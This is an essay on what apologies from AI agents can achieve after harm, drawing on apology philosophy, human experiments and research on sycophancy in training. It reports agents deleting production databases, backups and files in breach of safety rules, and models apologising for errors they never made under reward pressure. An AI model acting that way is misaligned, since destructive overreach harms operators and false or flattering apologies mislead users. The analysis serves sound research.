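# What an apology from an AI agent can and cannot accomplish after harm

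## What an apology is, and who is involved when an AI agent causes harm

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a software startup, in nine seconds. When asked, it listed the safety rules it had broken. The company's founder, Jer Crane (2026), called this list a written confession in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. What can such a statement from a machine accomplish for the people it has harmed?

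An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, send messages and change files, whereas a chatbot only converses. Both readily apologise after a mistake, and agents now make mistakes that delete people's work. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised. *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) reports that William Baude of the University of Chicago lost a year of lecture notes to an agent and later recovered them through Dropbox. The agent told him, "You're right to be angry. I deleted your files through my own carelessness." Those two sentences would be a decent apology from a colleague, even without the word "sorry".

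### Apologies and their relatives

In everyday use, an apology is a declaration of regret for having harmed or wronged someone, which is roughly the definition in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Apology*. That definition is too broad for classifying real messages, because people also declare regret when they have done nothing wrong. *On the moral permissibility of robot apologies* (Kureha, 2023) uses a narrower definition drawn from sociology and psychology, in which an apology is one kind of account, a statement someone makes to explain a wrong or unexpected act. The person who apologises admits that they did it, that it was wrong, and that they are responsible for it. A statement that lacks one of these admissions is usually an excuse, a justification or a denial.

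Suppose an assistant at a photography studio deletes the only copy of a couple's wedding photographs while clearing disk space. When the couple ask what happened, the assistant could answer in any of these ways.

| Form | What the assistant says | Missing admission |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I deleted your photographs. I should have checked for another copy, and it is my fault that I didn't." | None |
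| Excuse | "I deleted them, but my manager told me the folder was a duplicate." | I am responsible |
| Justification | "I deleted them, and I was right to. Your contract says we keep files for one year." | It was wrong |
| Denial | "I never touched that folder. The disk must have failed." | I did it |
| Sympathy | "I am sorry you have lost your photographs." | All three |
| Non-apology | "I am sorry if you were upset." | All three |

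The word "sorry" appears only in the sympathy and the non-apology, neither of which admits fault. Sympathy is fairly harmless, because nobody hears "I am sorry you had a bad day" as an admission of having caused it. The non-apology is worse because it uses the wording of an apology but treats the victim's feelings as the problem, so the listener cannot tell whether the speaker thinks the act was wrong. Bovens (2021), in *Reconciliation*, gives the example of the Danish newspaper editor who apologised for the hurt that cartoons of Muhammad had caused Muslims but not for printing them. Many Muslims rejected the apology, presumably for that reason.

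Regret about an outcome can also be the right response. Bovens describes a doctor who chooses the treatment that all the evidence favours, but the patient dies of an unforeseeable allergic reaction. The doctor can regret the death without owing an apology, because the doctor was not at fault. So the size of a loss does not determine whether anyone should apologise for it.

Researchers sometimes ignore these distinctions. In *Just Apologies*, the philosopher Nick Smith (2013) complains of studies that count every "sorry" as an apology, including "I'm sorry your grandmother passed away". His complaint is worth remembering when reading experiments on machines, where the "apology" may be two words in front of a corrected answer.

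Kureha calls the three admissions crucial but "not strictly essential", and adds that people can apologise without putting them into words, or without words at all. Apologies often also express regret, respect for the victim and a willingness to improve, but they don't have to. In one disputed case, researchers in Japan programmed an android, Erica, to say "I'm sorry, I didn't hear what you said" when its speech recognition failed. A reviewer of Kureha's paper thought this was no more an apology than "I am sorry that you had a bad day". Kureha disagreed, arguing that the sentence acknowledges responsibility for the failure, and noted that most people in Japan would hear it as an apology.

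Going by wording alone, the message to Baude contains all three admissions: the agent deleted the files, carelessness is a fault, and the carelessness was its own. The phrase "I broke something" in Fadilpašić's headline contains only an admission of the act.

### The fullest kind of apology

The three admissions are close to a minimum. Smith has spent much of his career describing the opposite extreme, which he calls the categorical apology. In *Varieties of Apologies*, a chapter of his book *I Was Wrong*, Smith (2008) presents it as the most robust and formal of a potentially infinite number of varieties. It has twelve features, which can be grouped by what they do for the victim.

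| Function | What the apologiser does |
|---|---|
| Telling what happened | States the facts; names each harm separately |
| Blame | Accepts blame; has the standing to accept it; names the moral principle that makes the act wrong; shares that principle with the victim |
| Remorse | Treats the victim as a moral agent; regrets the act without conditions; delivers the apology to the victim; has sincere intentions; feels fitting emotions, such as sorrow and guilt |
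| Repair and reform | Makes redress and commits to not doing it again (one feature in the list of twelve) |

Some of these need more explanation than a table can give. The best source for that is *Guidelines for Evaluating Apologies in Criminal Contexts* (Smith, 2017), which turns the list into questions for people who have to judge whether an offender is truly sorry.

Smith asks for a detailed account of the facts. A victim learns almost nothing from "I used poor judgment". The studio assistant would have to say which folder it deleted, when, and what check would have prevented the deletion. The account often includes the offender's state of mind, so someone who knowingly took a risk should not call the result unforeseeable. Naming each harm separately guards against apologising for what Smith calls the "wrong wrong". If the studio had known about the loss for a month and kept quiet, an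 apology for the slow reply would leave out both the deletion and the concealment.

Smith prefers "accepting blame" to "accepting responsibility" because "responsibility" has many meanings. A maintenance worker, for example, takes responsibility for cleaning up a mess that someone else made. The distinction matters once a company is involved, because the studio's owner could pay for a new photo session and "take responsibility" in this sense without conceding that anyone at the studio did anything wrong. Kureha's third admission, "I am responsible", has to mean blame if it is to distinguish an apology from an offer to fix the problem.

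Standing means being entitled to accept blame for a wrong because the wrong was one's own. A lawyer cannot feel guilt on a client's behalf. A parent who announces that a child "is very sorry and accepts blame" has not made the child's apology, although the parent can apologise for their own failings. Smith does allow others to help deliver an apology. For example, a translator can convey an offender's words to the victim without reducing their value, because the blame still belongs to the offender.

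The features under remorse concern the apologiser's attitude. In Smith's sense, regretting an act means thinking it a mistake and wishing it undone, so an offender who calls the act the best choice available still endorses it. What the person regrets also matters. Smith cites an Illinois defendant who told the court, "I regret getting in the situation that I got in". The appeal court concluded that he was sorry for what he had done to himself. Any benefit to the apologiser, such as a lighter sentence or a restored reputation, should be a by-product of the apology and not its main purpose. Emotion is also on the list, but Smith warns reviewers against overvaluing it, because a distraught person may have accepted no blame and "I am so very very deeply sorry" adds little to what an apology means.

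Reform takes the longest. A categorical apologiser never repeats the offence and proves it by resisting temptation, which nobody can verify on the day of the apology. Smith therefore treats an early apology as a promise whose value rises or falls with later conduct. Redress can come sooner. It should be proportionate, and a reviewer can learn more from what the offender sacrificed than from the amount. A small sum that a poor prisoner worked for may show more contrition than a large cheque from someone rich and unmoved.

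### A benchmark, and how ordinary apologies measure up

Hardly anyone apologises like this, but Smith does not treat the twelve features as a test that every apology must pass. He rejects the yes-or-no question of whether a statement "is or is not" an apology, and writes in the 2017 guidelines that apologies short of the categorical kind can still have meaning. The list is a benchmark for seeing what a given apology offers and what it leaves out. Harrison (2017), in *Apologies and Violence in Criminal Justice*, calls this a "regulative ideal", a term from philosophy. Some readers treat the list as a test. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, presents the features as validity conditions and concludes that an apology failing any of them is not a proper apology.

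The number of elements has also varied. The first version, *The categorical apology* (2005), had nine, and the 2017 guidelines have thirteen because they count reform and redress separately. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Justice Through Apologies*, Smith also reduces the list to four demands: give a detailed account of what happened, accept blame as appropriate, provide compensation, and do not repeat the offence. A fitting apology for a given wrong may need far less than the full set, according to the same review, so a person who steps on a stranger's foot does not owe a statement of moral principles.

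Accounts of apology differ on how much sincerity should count. Smith puts sincere regret near the centre. The philosopher Richard Joyce holds that sincerity is usually desirable but not necessary, and that insincere apologies can serve useful social functions. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *I Was Wrong* suggests that the two views are closer than Smith thinks, since Joyce can grant that most people who want an apology want a sincere one, and Smith grants that even deceptive apologies serve social functions. If an apology can be useful without sincerity, then an apology from a machine might be partly useful even if the machine feels nothing.

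A rote apology is a stock apology that carries little weight and falls far below the benchmark. The standard example is the recorded "we apologise for the delay" that a bank plays to waiting callers. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) say in *Chatbot apologies* that the recording acknowledges a fact, reaches the person affected and perhaps has one or two more of Smith's features, but that music would serve the caller about as well. A human can also give a rote apology, by reading "sorry for the delay" from a script.

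Most apologies from language models are wordier than that. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, an experiment on what users prefer, separate two wordier kinds by the features that each brings forward. An explanatory apology fills in the causal story of how the wrong came about, and so it emphasises the facts, the harms and the speaker's standing as the one who did it. An empathic apology dwells on the harm to the victim and on regret, guilt and sympathy. If an agent had deleted the wedding photographs, the three kinds might run as follows:

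- Rote: "I'm sorry for the inconvenience."
- Explanatory: "I'm sorry. I compared folders by name and not by content, so I treated your only copy as a duplicate."
- Empathic: "I'm so sorry. Those were the only pictures of your wedding day, and losing them must be awful."

Neither explanatory nor empathic apologies, as Ashktorab and colleagues define them, emphasize accepting blame, reform or redress. Either kind could include these, but an apology can be long, specific and warm without them. In the experiment, every version came with the same correction of the original mistake, so participants compared only the apologies. Real messages do not always fit one category. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, a coding agent that wiped a developer's whole profile directory replied "Sorry, typo", which combines a rote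 apology with a one-word explanation.

Magnus and two other philosophers argue that a chatbot can offer only a rote apology, however elaborate the wording. Ashktorab and colleagues, a team that includes all three, set that issue aside for their experiment and count a chatbot's words as an apology if the same words, said sincerely by a person, would be one. This working definition is convenient for discussing agents, but it leaves open whether the words do what a person's apology does.

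### What the machine is

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, a small piece at a time. Developers train it on an enormous amount of human writing and then adjust it towards the behaviour they want. By itself, it can only produce text.

Developers turn a model into an agent by adding software that acts on part of that text. If the model produces a command to delete a folder, for example, the software runs the command and returns the result to the model as further text to continue from. This repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it. Unlike a chatbot, which only displays its text, an agent that writes "delete the folder" in the right format may empty a disk before anyone reads the words.

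An AI agent's fluent use of "I" can suggest more memory than it has. Within a session, the model receives the conversation so far as part of its input, including any commands and results that the software passes along. Nothing carries over to the next session unless someone supplies it, for instance through notes saved by a memory feature or a log file that the agent can open. Magnus and colleagues wrote in 2025 that better versions of chatbots had memory features, free versions often did not, and some users turned them off for privacy.

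A model can apologise for something it has no record of. In AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, ChatGPT apologised in a new conversation for having advised the user to trade a cow for three beans, advice it had never given. Magnus and colleagues got a similar result from Microsoft's Copilot in October 2024. They opened a conversation by saying that an earlier wrong answer had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and wanted to "help make things right", but it had no details of the supposed error and asked what the topic had been.

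### Who is involved

When a human assistant deletes a couple's photographs, the person who did wrong is also the person who apologises, and the couple know whom to be angry with. If an AI agent deletes them instead, several parties share those roles.

The model produced the destructive command. The developer is the company that trained the model, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The operator is the person or organisation that set up the agent, gave it access and kept it running, in this case the studio. The user is whoever typed the instruction to clear the disk, perhaps an employee who had no say in what the agent could reach. The couple are injured third parties, who never gave the agent an instruction and may not have known it existed.

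Often more companies are involved. At PocketOS, Anthropic supplied the model, Cursor the coding tool and Railway the hosting. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reported that Crane put more weight on the systems around the model than on the model's decision.

One person can also fill several roles. Baude both used the agent and lost the files, so the apology at least reached the person the agent had harmed. In the studio case, the agent's message would appear on the employee's screen, and the couple would hear of it only if someone passed it on. Under Smith's list, an apology must reach the victim, but an agent that attacks a stranger's reputation online, or gives a customer's private details to the wrong person, may apologize to someone it hasn't harmed.

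The person reading the message may also wonder who is really speaking. Kureha uses "robot apology" only as shorthand, because in his view developers or operators make the robot apologise. Developers and operators can also apologise themselves, as Microsoft did after its chatbot Tay spread hate speech in 2016.

Smith's features mostly describe what the apologiser contributes. Whether the apology works depends partly on the recipient, who may accept or refuse it. An apology is usually meant, among other things, to restore the recipient's willingness to rely on the offender. Including that one, an apology between people has five functions, and each can be put as a question about an AI agent.

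- Does the agent's message tell the victim what happened, truthfully and in enough detail to be of use?
- Can an agent accept blame, and if it cannot, who should?
- Does the apology do anything to repair the damage?
- What is a promise to change worth from a system that may not remember making it?
- Does the apology restore trust, and does the agent deserve the trust it gets back?

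## What apologies achieve between people

Most of what researchers know about the effects of apologies comes from experiments in which one person wrongs another or a company lets down a customer. These results are the usual baseline for studying apologies by machines. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024), a review of apologies by robots and other AI systems, starts from the human findings because people tend to apply the same social habits to computers without noticing.

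An apology can work in several senses. The victim may forgive the offender, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as giving up moral anger and the desire for revenge. The victim may trust the offender again, and so be willing to depend on them and risk another disappointment. If the offender is a company, the customer may keep spending money there. A woman can forgive her brother for crashing her car but not trust him enough to lend him another. A commuter may keep paying a train company that he neither forgives nor trusts, because no other company serves his town.

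*Walk the Talk* (Szanton et al., 2025) cites experiments in which even children of four or five forgave more readily after an apology, though it also notes individual differences and exceptions. Trust and spending are harder to restore.

### Which parts of an apology matter most

*An Exploration of the Structure of Effective Apologies* (Lewicki, Polin and Lount, 2016) divides apologies into six components: regret, an explanation, an admission of responsibility, a promise not to do it again, an offer of repair and a request for forgiveness. Smith's categorical apology contains all of these in some form except the request for forgiveness. In two studies, 333 adults and then 422 students judged apologies that contained one or several of the six components, from a job applicant who had filed an incorrect tax return for a client.

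Apologies with more components worked better, but some components mattered more than others. The Association for Psychological Science's *Effective Apologies Include Six Elements* lists admitting responsibility, explaining what happened and offering repair as the three most important, with responsibility well ahead of the rest. Asking for forgiveness mattered least. The empathic apologies described earlier, which dwell on the victim's loss and the speaker's regret, can therefore be long and warm without including any of the top three.

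In the study described in *The six elements of an effective apology, according to science* (2016), half the participants learned that an applicant had misunderstood the tax rules, and half that he had knowingly broken them. The value of each component of an apology was the same in both cases, but participants were less willing to accept any apology for deliberate misfiling.

The people who gave these ratings were judging written statements from an applicant who had not harmed them, and their ratings probably overstate how well a victim would receive a real apology. The Association for Psychological Science also describes work by De Cremer and colleagues, who found that people react less positively to an apology than they expect to. The ranking of the components may still hold, since the overestimate presumably applies to all of them, but the scores don't reliably predict how a victim will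 react.

### Mistakes and dishonesty

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, compared apologies with denials. They asked 200 students to imagine hiring a senior tax accountant and showed them a filmed interview in which the recruiter mentioned a report that the applicant had understated a client's income in her last job. In some versions she had allegedly done so because she didn't know the tax rules (a failure of competence), and in others she had allegedly done so on purpose (a failure of integrity). The applicant then either apologised, taking responsibility and saying it would not happen again, or denied the allegation and blamed office politics.

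The table gives the students' average willingness to hire her on a seven-point scale. The figures for before and after the accusation come from a pilot with 71 other students, so comparisons with the remaining columns are approximate.

| Alleged failure | Before the accusation | After the accusation | After an apology | After a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 5.28 | 3.26 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
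| Integrity | 4.84 | 2.00 | 3.57 | 4.45 |

Neither an apology nor a denial fully restored trust. An apology did slightly better than a denial when the alleged problem was ignorance, and much worse when it was dishonesty.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to how people judge character. One good performance is strong evidence of skill, because an unskilled person could not have managed it, while a bad performance is weaker evidence because skilled people have bad days. Honest behaviour proves little, since dishonest people also behave honestly much of the time, but a single theft is strong evidence that someone is a thief. Admitting a mistake therefore does the speaker little harm, and the listener can believe that they will do better. Admitting fraud confirms the listener's worst suspicion, and no promise can easily outweigh that. Matteo Fuoli and colleagues (2017) write that experiments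 on trust between people have consistently found this advantage for denial after integrity failures.

When the alleged problem was ignorance, students rated the applicant's competence about the same whether she apologised (4.56) or denied it (4.46). Both ratings were below the 5.64 the pilot group gave her before the accusation. But students rated her integrity higher after an apology (5.32) than after a denial (4.27). They seem to have concluded that she was honest but might still get the tax rules wrong. That is a sensible conclusion, and it is a reason not to treat restored goodwill as evidence of restored ability.

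In a second study, 444 students also read a memo reporting that the state accountancy board had found the applicant guilty or innocent. If she was guilty, students were more willing to hire her when she had apologised than when she had lied, even if the misfiling was deliberate (4.07 against 2.82). But when it was deliberate, they rated her integrity about as low after an apology (2.63) as after a false denial (2.72). Kim and colleagues worry that this rewards liars, and suggest that managers give more credit for honesty.

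Apologising also hurt an applicant who was innocent. Among students who learned that she had been falsely accused of deliberate misfiling, willingness to hire her averaged 4.38 if she had apologised and 5.67 if she had denied it. An apology for something one didn't do is a false statement, and people seem to treat it as one. This is a reason to be wary of a chatbot that apologises for advice it never gave.

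The tax return was equally wrong in every version of the interview, so the difference came entirely from how the recruiter described the cause. Many real failures can be described as either a mistake or deliberate misconduct. "I deleted the wrong folder" describes a mistake, whereas the PocketOS agent's list of the safety rules it had broken sounds like an admission of deliberate misconduct, whether or not anything in the model corresponded to a decision to disobey.

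### Why a costly apology is more informative

When someone apologizes, the victim usually can't tell whether they mean it. Economists and biologists use the idea of costly signalling to explain honest communication in such situations. A signal is believable if a dishonest sender would lose more by sending it than they would gain from the deception.

Suppose Maya lends a camera to a friend, who returns it a week late, after she needed it for a job. The friend might be sincere, having forgotten and wanting to keep the friendship, or insincere, having done as they pleased and hoping to borrow the camera again. Maya can't tell which, so she puts the chance of sincerity at 50%. On an arbitrary scale, a sincere friend values the relationship at 100, while an insincere friend values it at 20, the worth of another free loan. Either friend will apologise if it might save the relationship and the burden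 of apologising is less than the relationship is worth to them.

| Cost of apologising | Sincere friend (100) | Insincere friend (20) | Chance that an apologiser is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | Apologises | Apologises | 50% |
| 50 | Apologises | Stays silent | 100% |
| 150 | Stays silent | Stays silent | Nobody apologises |

If apologising costs 50, perhaps because the friend gives up a day's paid work to help Maya redo the job, only a sincere friend will apologise. Maya can then tell whether her friend is sincere. Any cost between 20 and 100 has the same effect.

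If apologising requires no sacrifice, sincere and insincere friends both do it. Out of 100 such friends, Maya would hear apologies from 50 sincere ones and 50 insincere ones, so the chance that any given apologiser is sincere is 50/(50 + 50), or 50%. That was her estimate before anyone spoke, so she has learned nothing about her friend's intentions from the apology, however well the friend phrased it.

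Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009), in *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?*, give a formal version. Let *a* be the cost of apologising, *e* the gain from exploiting the victim once, *c* the gain from one round of cooperation, and *w* the probability that the relationship continues for another round. The expected number of future rounds is then *w*/(1 − *w*). A costly apology separates the sincere from the insincere when

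*e* < *a* < *c* × *w*/(1 − *w*).

The left side excludes the exploiter, who will not give up more than one act of exploitation is worth. The right side ensures that the sincere offender still gains by doing so. Maya's example fits if each round of friendship is worth 25 and the chance of another round is 80%, which gives 0.8/0.2 = 4 expected rounds, worth 100 in total. In this model, sincere offenders are those who value this particular relationship enough to be good partners in future, whether or not they feel remorse.

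Ohtsubo and Watanabe tested whether Japanese students find an apology more sincere when it costs the offender something. In the first experiment, 60 students imagined that a friend had kept their electronic dictionary for a week while they needed it for homework. They thought the friend more sincere if the apology came with lunch. But lunch also benefits the victim, which may have affected their judgement. The second experiment, with 77 students, therefore used costs that did nothing for the victim, such as rebooking a flight to apologise sooner. The students again found the costly apology more sincere.

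The third experiment put students in an unfair situation instead of asking them to imagine one. The experimenters told each of 42 students that an anonymous partner, who was in fact fictitious, had kept 800 of 1,000 yen and left them 200. Every student then received the same handwritten note, which read, "I am sorry but I had no choice." Half the students believed that the partner had paid the experimenter 500 yen to send it, and half that the partner had copied a free ready-made message. Students again rated the paid apology as more sincere. In all three experiments, the difference was around one standard deviation, which is large for psychology. The students could also send a complaint in reply. Seven of the 21 who had received the free apology did, compared with one of the 21 who had received the paid one, and that student wrote on the form that the partner wouldn't really pay.

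A follow-up suggests that victims respond to an offender's choice to lose something for their sake, not just to the offender's suffering. Students read about an offender who chose to wait an hour outside the victim's workplace to apologise, or one who lost an hour at a station because of a train accident. They rated the apology's sincerity at 4.67 out of 5 after the voluntary wait. After the accidental delay, the rating was 3.41, no better than the 3.83 for an apology that involved no lost time.

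The effect also appears outside Japan. In *Are costly apologies universally perceived as being sincere?*, Ohtsubo, Watanabe and colleagues tested costly apologies in seven countries, including Chile, Indonesia and the Netherlands, and found a similar advantage. There is also some evidence about offenders. *Checking Boxes for Making an Apology* describes earlier work showing that people are more willing to make a costly apology to partners they value more, as the model requires.

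People can believe that someone is sorry without forgiving them. In *Apology Cost Is More Strongly Associated With Perceived Sincerity Than Forgiveness*, Ohtsubo and Higuchi tried to replicate an earlier finding that, after an unintentional wrong, a costly apology seems more sincere but doesn't make the victim more forgiving. They didn't replicate that pattern, but cost was more strongly linked to perceived sincerity than to forgiveness. Ohtsubo and Watanabe had already pointed out that forgiveness also depends on what the victim stands to gain from the relationship and how much another betrayal would harm them.

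### Free apologies that work anyway

Victims plainly don't ignore apologies that involve no sacrifice, although the signalling account, taken literally, implies that they should. Part of the reason may be that apologies between people rarely come without some sacrifice or risk. Chicago Booth's *What prevents us from saying sorry* describes how someone who apologises first after a quarrel risks appearing to carry all the blame, and losing the right to retaliate, if the other person doesn't reciprocate. A standard email from a company involves very little of this risk, and a language model's apology takes almost no resources to produce.

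Yet even an apology emailed by a company can work. *The Power of Apology* (Abeler, Calaki and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment with a firm that made more than 10,000 sales a month on eBay's German site. The firm asked all 632 customers who left a neutral or negative rating between November 2007 and April 2008 to withdraw it. The customers didn't know they were in an experiment. Some received an apology, and others were offered €2.50 or €5, a fair sum when the average purchase cost about €23.

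| Message | Customers who withdrew the rating |
|---|---|
| Apology | 44.8% |
| Offer of €2.50 | 19.3% |
| Offer of €5 | 22.9% |

The apology was not very good. The firm blamed the manufacturer for the delay and said that it had no direct influence on the delivery time, so under the definitions given earlier the message was an excuse, even though it included the word "sorry". The customers also had good reason to suspect the firm's motives, since it wanted its rating restored.

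The experiment has two weaknesses. No group received a bare request with neither money nor an apology, so it is unclear how much the apology achieved by itself. The offers of money expressed no regret and included a request for bank details, so they may have looked like bribes. The experiment does show that a few polite sentences, which cost almost nothing, can work better than a small payment offered this way.

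Laboratory evidence also suggests that words alone can be effective in some circumstances. Fischbacher and Utikal (2010), in *On the Acceptance of Apologies*, found that people who had harmed someone apologised particularly when they feared punishment and when their intentions were hard to read. When intentions were unclear, victims punished less often if they received an apology, even though such apologies look self-serving. Ohtsubo and Watanabe review three experiments with repeated games for money. One found almost no benefit from free apologies, another found a small benefit that grew when the apology was costly, and the third found a benefit that did not depend on cost.

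One plausible reason why an apology without payment might help is that it shows respect. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an offender who apologises recognises the victim as a moral equal and can help to restore the victim's self-respect. A victim who already knows that the harm was an accident may still want that recognition, so an apology can be valuable even if the victim learns nothing new about the offender. The eBay customers may have preferred having their complaint taken seriously to being offered money for it.

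Apologising is also a ritual. Where everybody apologises, people learn little from an apology but notice when one is missing. Fischbacher and Utikal found that victims expect an apology and punish those who fail to give one. If Maya's friend returned the camera late without apologising, Maya would think worse of them. Abeler and colleagues suggest that an apology may also trigger a habit of forgiving that people find hard to override, and that customers may not realise they are dealing with an employee whose job is to send apologies.

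An apology can also give the victim useful information. Harland and colleagues point out that an offender who explains what happened helps the victim see what went wrong and adjust their expectations. If Maya's friend admits to dropping the camera, Maya can check the lens. A true admission is useful to her even if the friend feels no regret. The signalling argument doesn't affect this benefit, because it concerns what an apology reveals about the offender's intentions.

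None of these benefits guarantees that a customer will come back. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) describes a much larger test, on 1.5 million Uber riders in the United States in 2017. Three of the four economists who ran it worked for Uber at the time. Riders entered the experiment when their trip was among the most delayed 5% of trips in their city, typically at least 10 to 15 minutes late. An hour later they received one of three apologies, a $5 coupon, both, or nothing. The researchers then tracked their spending for 84 days.

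An earlier analysis had suggested that riders spend 5–10% less after a very late trip. Apologies alone recovered almost none of that lost spending. Riders who received nothing spent an average of $45.42 over the next week, and those who received only an apology spent $45.75. That small gain was no longer statistically significant once the economists adjusted for differences between the riders. Over the full 84 days, the apology-only riders spent slightly less than those who had received nothing. The coupon raised spending by about 1.5% in the first week, even after subtracting its value, and adding the basic apology to the coupon made no difference.

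The wording didn't matter much either. One email admitted blame ("that's our fault"), the component of an apology that Lewicki and colleagues' participants valued most, but it did no better than the others. However, riders opened only about 30% of the emails, which weakens this evidence against admitting blame.

Halperin and colleagues see the coupon as a costly apology. In support, they found that a coupon sent after a late ride raised spending more than one sent at a random time. The comparison isn't clean, since riders could use the random coupon several times and each use reduced the net spending figure. Still, in a separate experiment at Via, another ride-sharing company, a $5 coupon after a bad ride increased spending, while an apology without a coupon had no significant effect.

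The eBay and Uber results need not conflict, because the studies measured different things. Withdrawing a bad rating is close to forgiveness. It takes a click and exposes the customer to no further risk. Booking another ride costs money and may mean arriving late again. The students in Kim and colleagues' study were in between, since they reported how far they would trust the applicant but had no real business to lose if they were wrong.

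### Apologising again

An apology that includes a promise also sets a standard for judging the next failure. Halperin and colleagues model this as a bargain in which the customer accepts the apology and stays, but will leave at once if the company fails again. A company that expects to be punctual can accept those terms, but one that expects more late rides would do better not to apologize. An apology that requires no immediate sacrifice can therefore be informative, because the penalty comes later and falls mainly on companies that break their word. Ohtsubo and Watanabe doubt that such threats work, because a victim who accepts an apology made without sacrifice has shown a reluctance to punish, so the offender may not take the threat seriously.

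The Uber experiment tested apologies for repeated late trips. After a second late trip, some riders received a second apology and others did not, and the economists did the same after a third. A second apology with a coupon made no significant difference to spending. A third apology with another $5 coupon made riders spend less and take fewer rides than people who had also had three late trips but only two apologies. Without a coupon, the third apology had no significant effect.

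Halperin and colleagues conclude that companies should apologise sparingly, ideally after unusual failures that are unlikely to happen again soon. They argue that customers treated each apology as a promise and resented the broken ones. The test of repeated apologies used riders whose first email had said "we're working hard to give you arrival times that you can count on", so the results may reflect the effect of repeated promises more than that of repeated regret.

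## How language models learn to apologise

A language model apologises because training has made an apology a likely response to a complaint, whereas people do so because they feel guilty, fear punishment or want to save a friendship. The training usually has three stages, and each contributes to the model's tendency to apologise.

### From human text to a polite assistant

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to continue human writing, including emails, novels and forum threads in which one person complains and another says sorry. It therefore learns how apologies are worded and where they tend to occur. It learns to use the first person in the same way. Magnus and colleagues point out that a chatbot can write "I" only because its training text contains so much first-person language.

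Given a customer's complaint, a pretrained model might continue with a second complaint instead of answering the first, since complaints often appear in lists. In the second stage, instruction tuning, developers train the model on many requests paired with good replies. These replies are mostly courteous, so the model learns to answer complaints courteously.

The third stage is preference training. Raters see two replies to the same conversation and choose the better one. Developers then train a separate reward model to predict these choices by giving each reply a score, *r*(*x*, *y*), where *x* is the conversation so far and *y* is the reply. In the standard version, the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends on the difference between their scores:

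P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B)])).

Finally, developers adjust the language model to maximise

average *r*(*x*, *y*) − β × (distance from the model before this stage).

The second term stops the model from drifting too far in pursuit of high scores, and β sets how strongly it does so. If the training reaches its optimum, the odds that the model writes A and not B change like this:

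new odds = old odds × exp([*r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B)] / β).

Suppose a user complains that a chatbot gave the wrong date for a meeting, but the date was right. One reply apologises for the mistake, and another politely explains that the date is correct. Raters who don't look up the date might prefer the apology 70% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the apology by about 5.4. A model that was equally likely to write either reply before training would then apologise about 84% of the time.

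If the raters do look up the date, they might prefer reply B 80% of the time. The same calculation then divides the odds of the apology by 16, and the model apologises only about 6% of the time. The objective doesn't refer to the date itself, so the truth affects the model only through the raters' choices. When raters can't tell an imaginary error from a real one, apologising for either can earn the same reward.

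In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive a more general result about sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what pleases or agrees with the user rather than what is true. To a first approximation, preference training makes a model agree more with users' beliefs if agreeing replies score higher on average than other replies. Agreeing replies often had higher average scores in their computational experiments. The paper also derives a correction that subtracts a penalty for agreement from the reward.

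### Which stage is responsible

Researchers usually suspect that preference training makes language models sycophantic. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, trace this view partly to Sharma and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that a model trained on human approval learns to earn it. Researchers have since tested the idea on open models whose developers released saved copies, called checkpoints, from each stage of training.

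Results from Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, suggest that preference training deserves less of the blame for sycophancy. They ran three sycophancy tests on each of three small open models. After instruction tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Instruction tuning also used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training.

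One weakness of this evidence is that developers often use larger models to write the examples for instruction tuning. Those models have had preference training, so raters' tastes may have reached the small models indirectly, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

Yao and colleagues distinguish between deferring to a claim in the question ("I think the answer is B") and abandoning an answer when the user objects to it. Models deferred to claims after pretraining alone. But when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers, while the fully trained ones typically gave up more than half of the answers they had held least firmly. Abandoning an answer is closer to apologising, and models already did it after instruction tuning. Later preference training reduced this behaviour in one family of models and increased it in another.

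In a larger study, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models and found that most yielded to users even earlier, before any instruction tuning or preference training. In one model, OLMo-3 7B, yielding rose sharply when its developers added instruction-style text late in pretraining. The two studies may disagree partly because Huang and Cai supplied the model's first answers themselves, on moral questions, whereas Yao and colleagues challenged the model's own factual answers. Pretrained models are also hard to test in conversation because they have not yet been trained for it.

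All of these studies measured agreement, not apologies, so applying their findings to apologies is an inference. Most plausibly, a model learns to apologise largely from examples of people and assistants apologising, and preference training then strengthens or weakens the habit depending on what raters reward.

### Apologies for things that never happened

If models apologise because a complaint makes an apology likely, they should sometimes apologise for things they never did, as ChatGPT did over the cow and the three beans. AI Weirdness describes another invented complaint, in which a user said ChatGPT's advice had led a startup to hire a giraffe as chief executive. ChatGPT expressed regret for relying on "superficial traits" and paying too little attention to "opposable thumbs". When the same user accused it of releasing dinosaurs in Central Park, it apologised and said robotic ducks were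 already leading them away.

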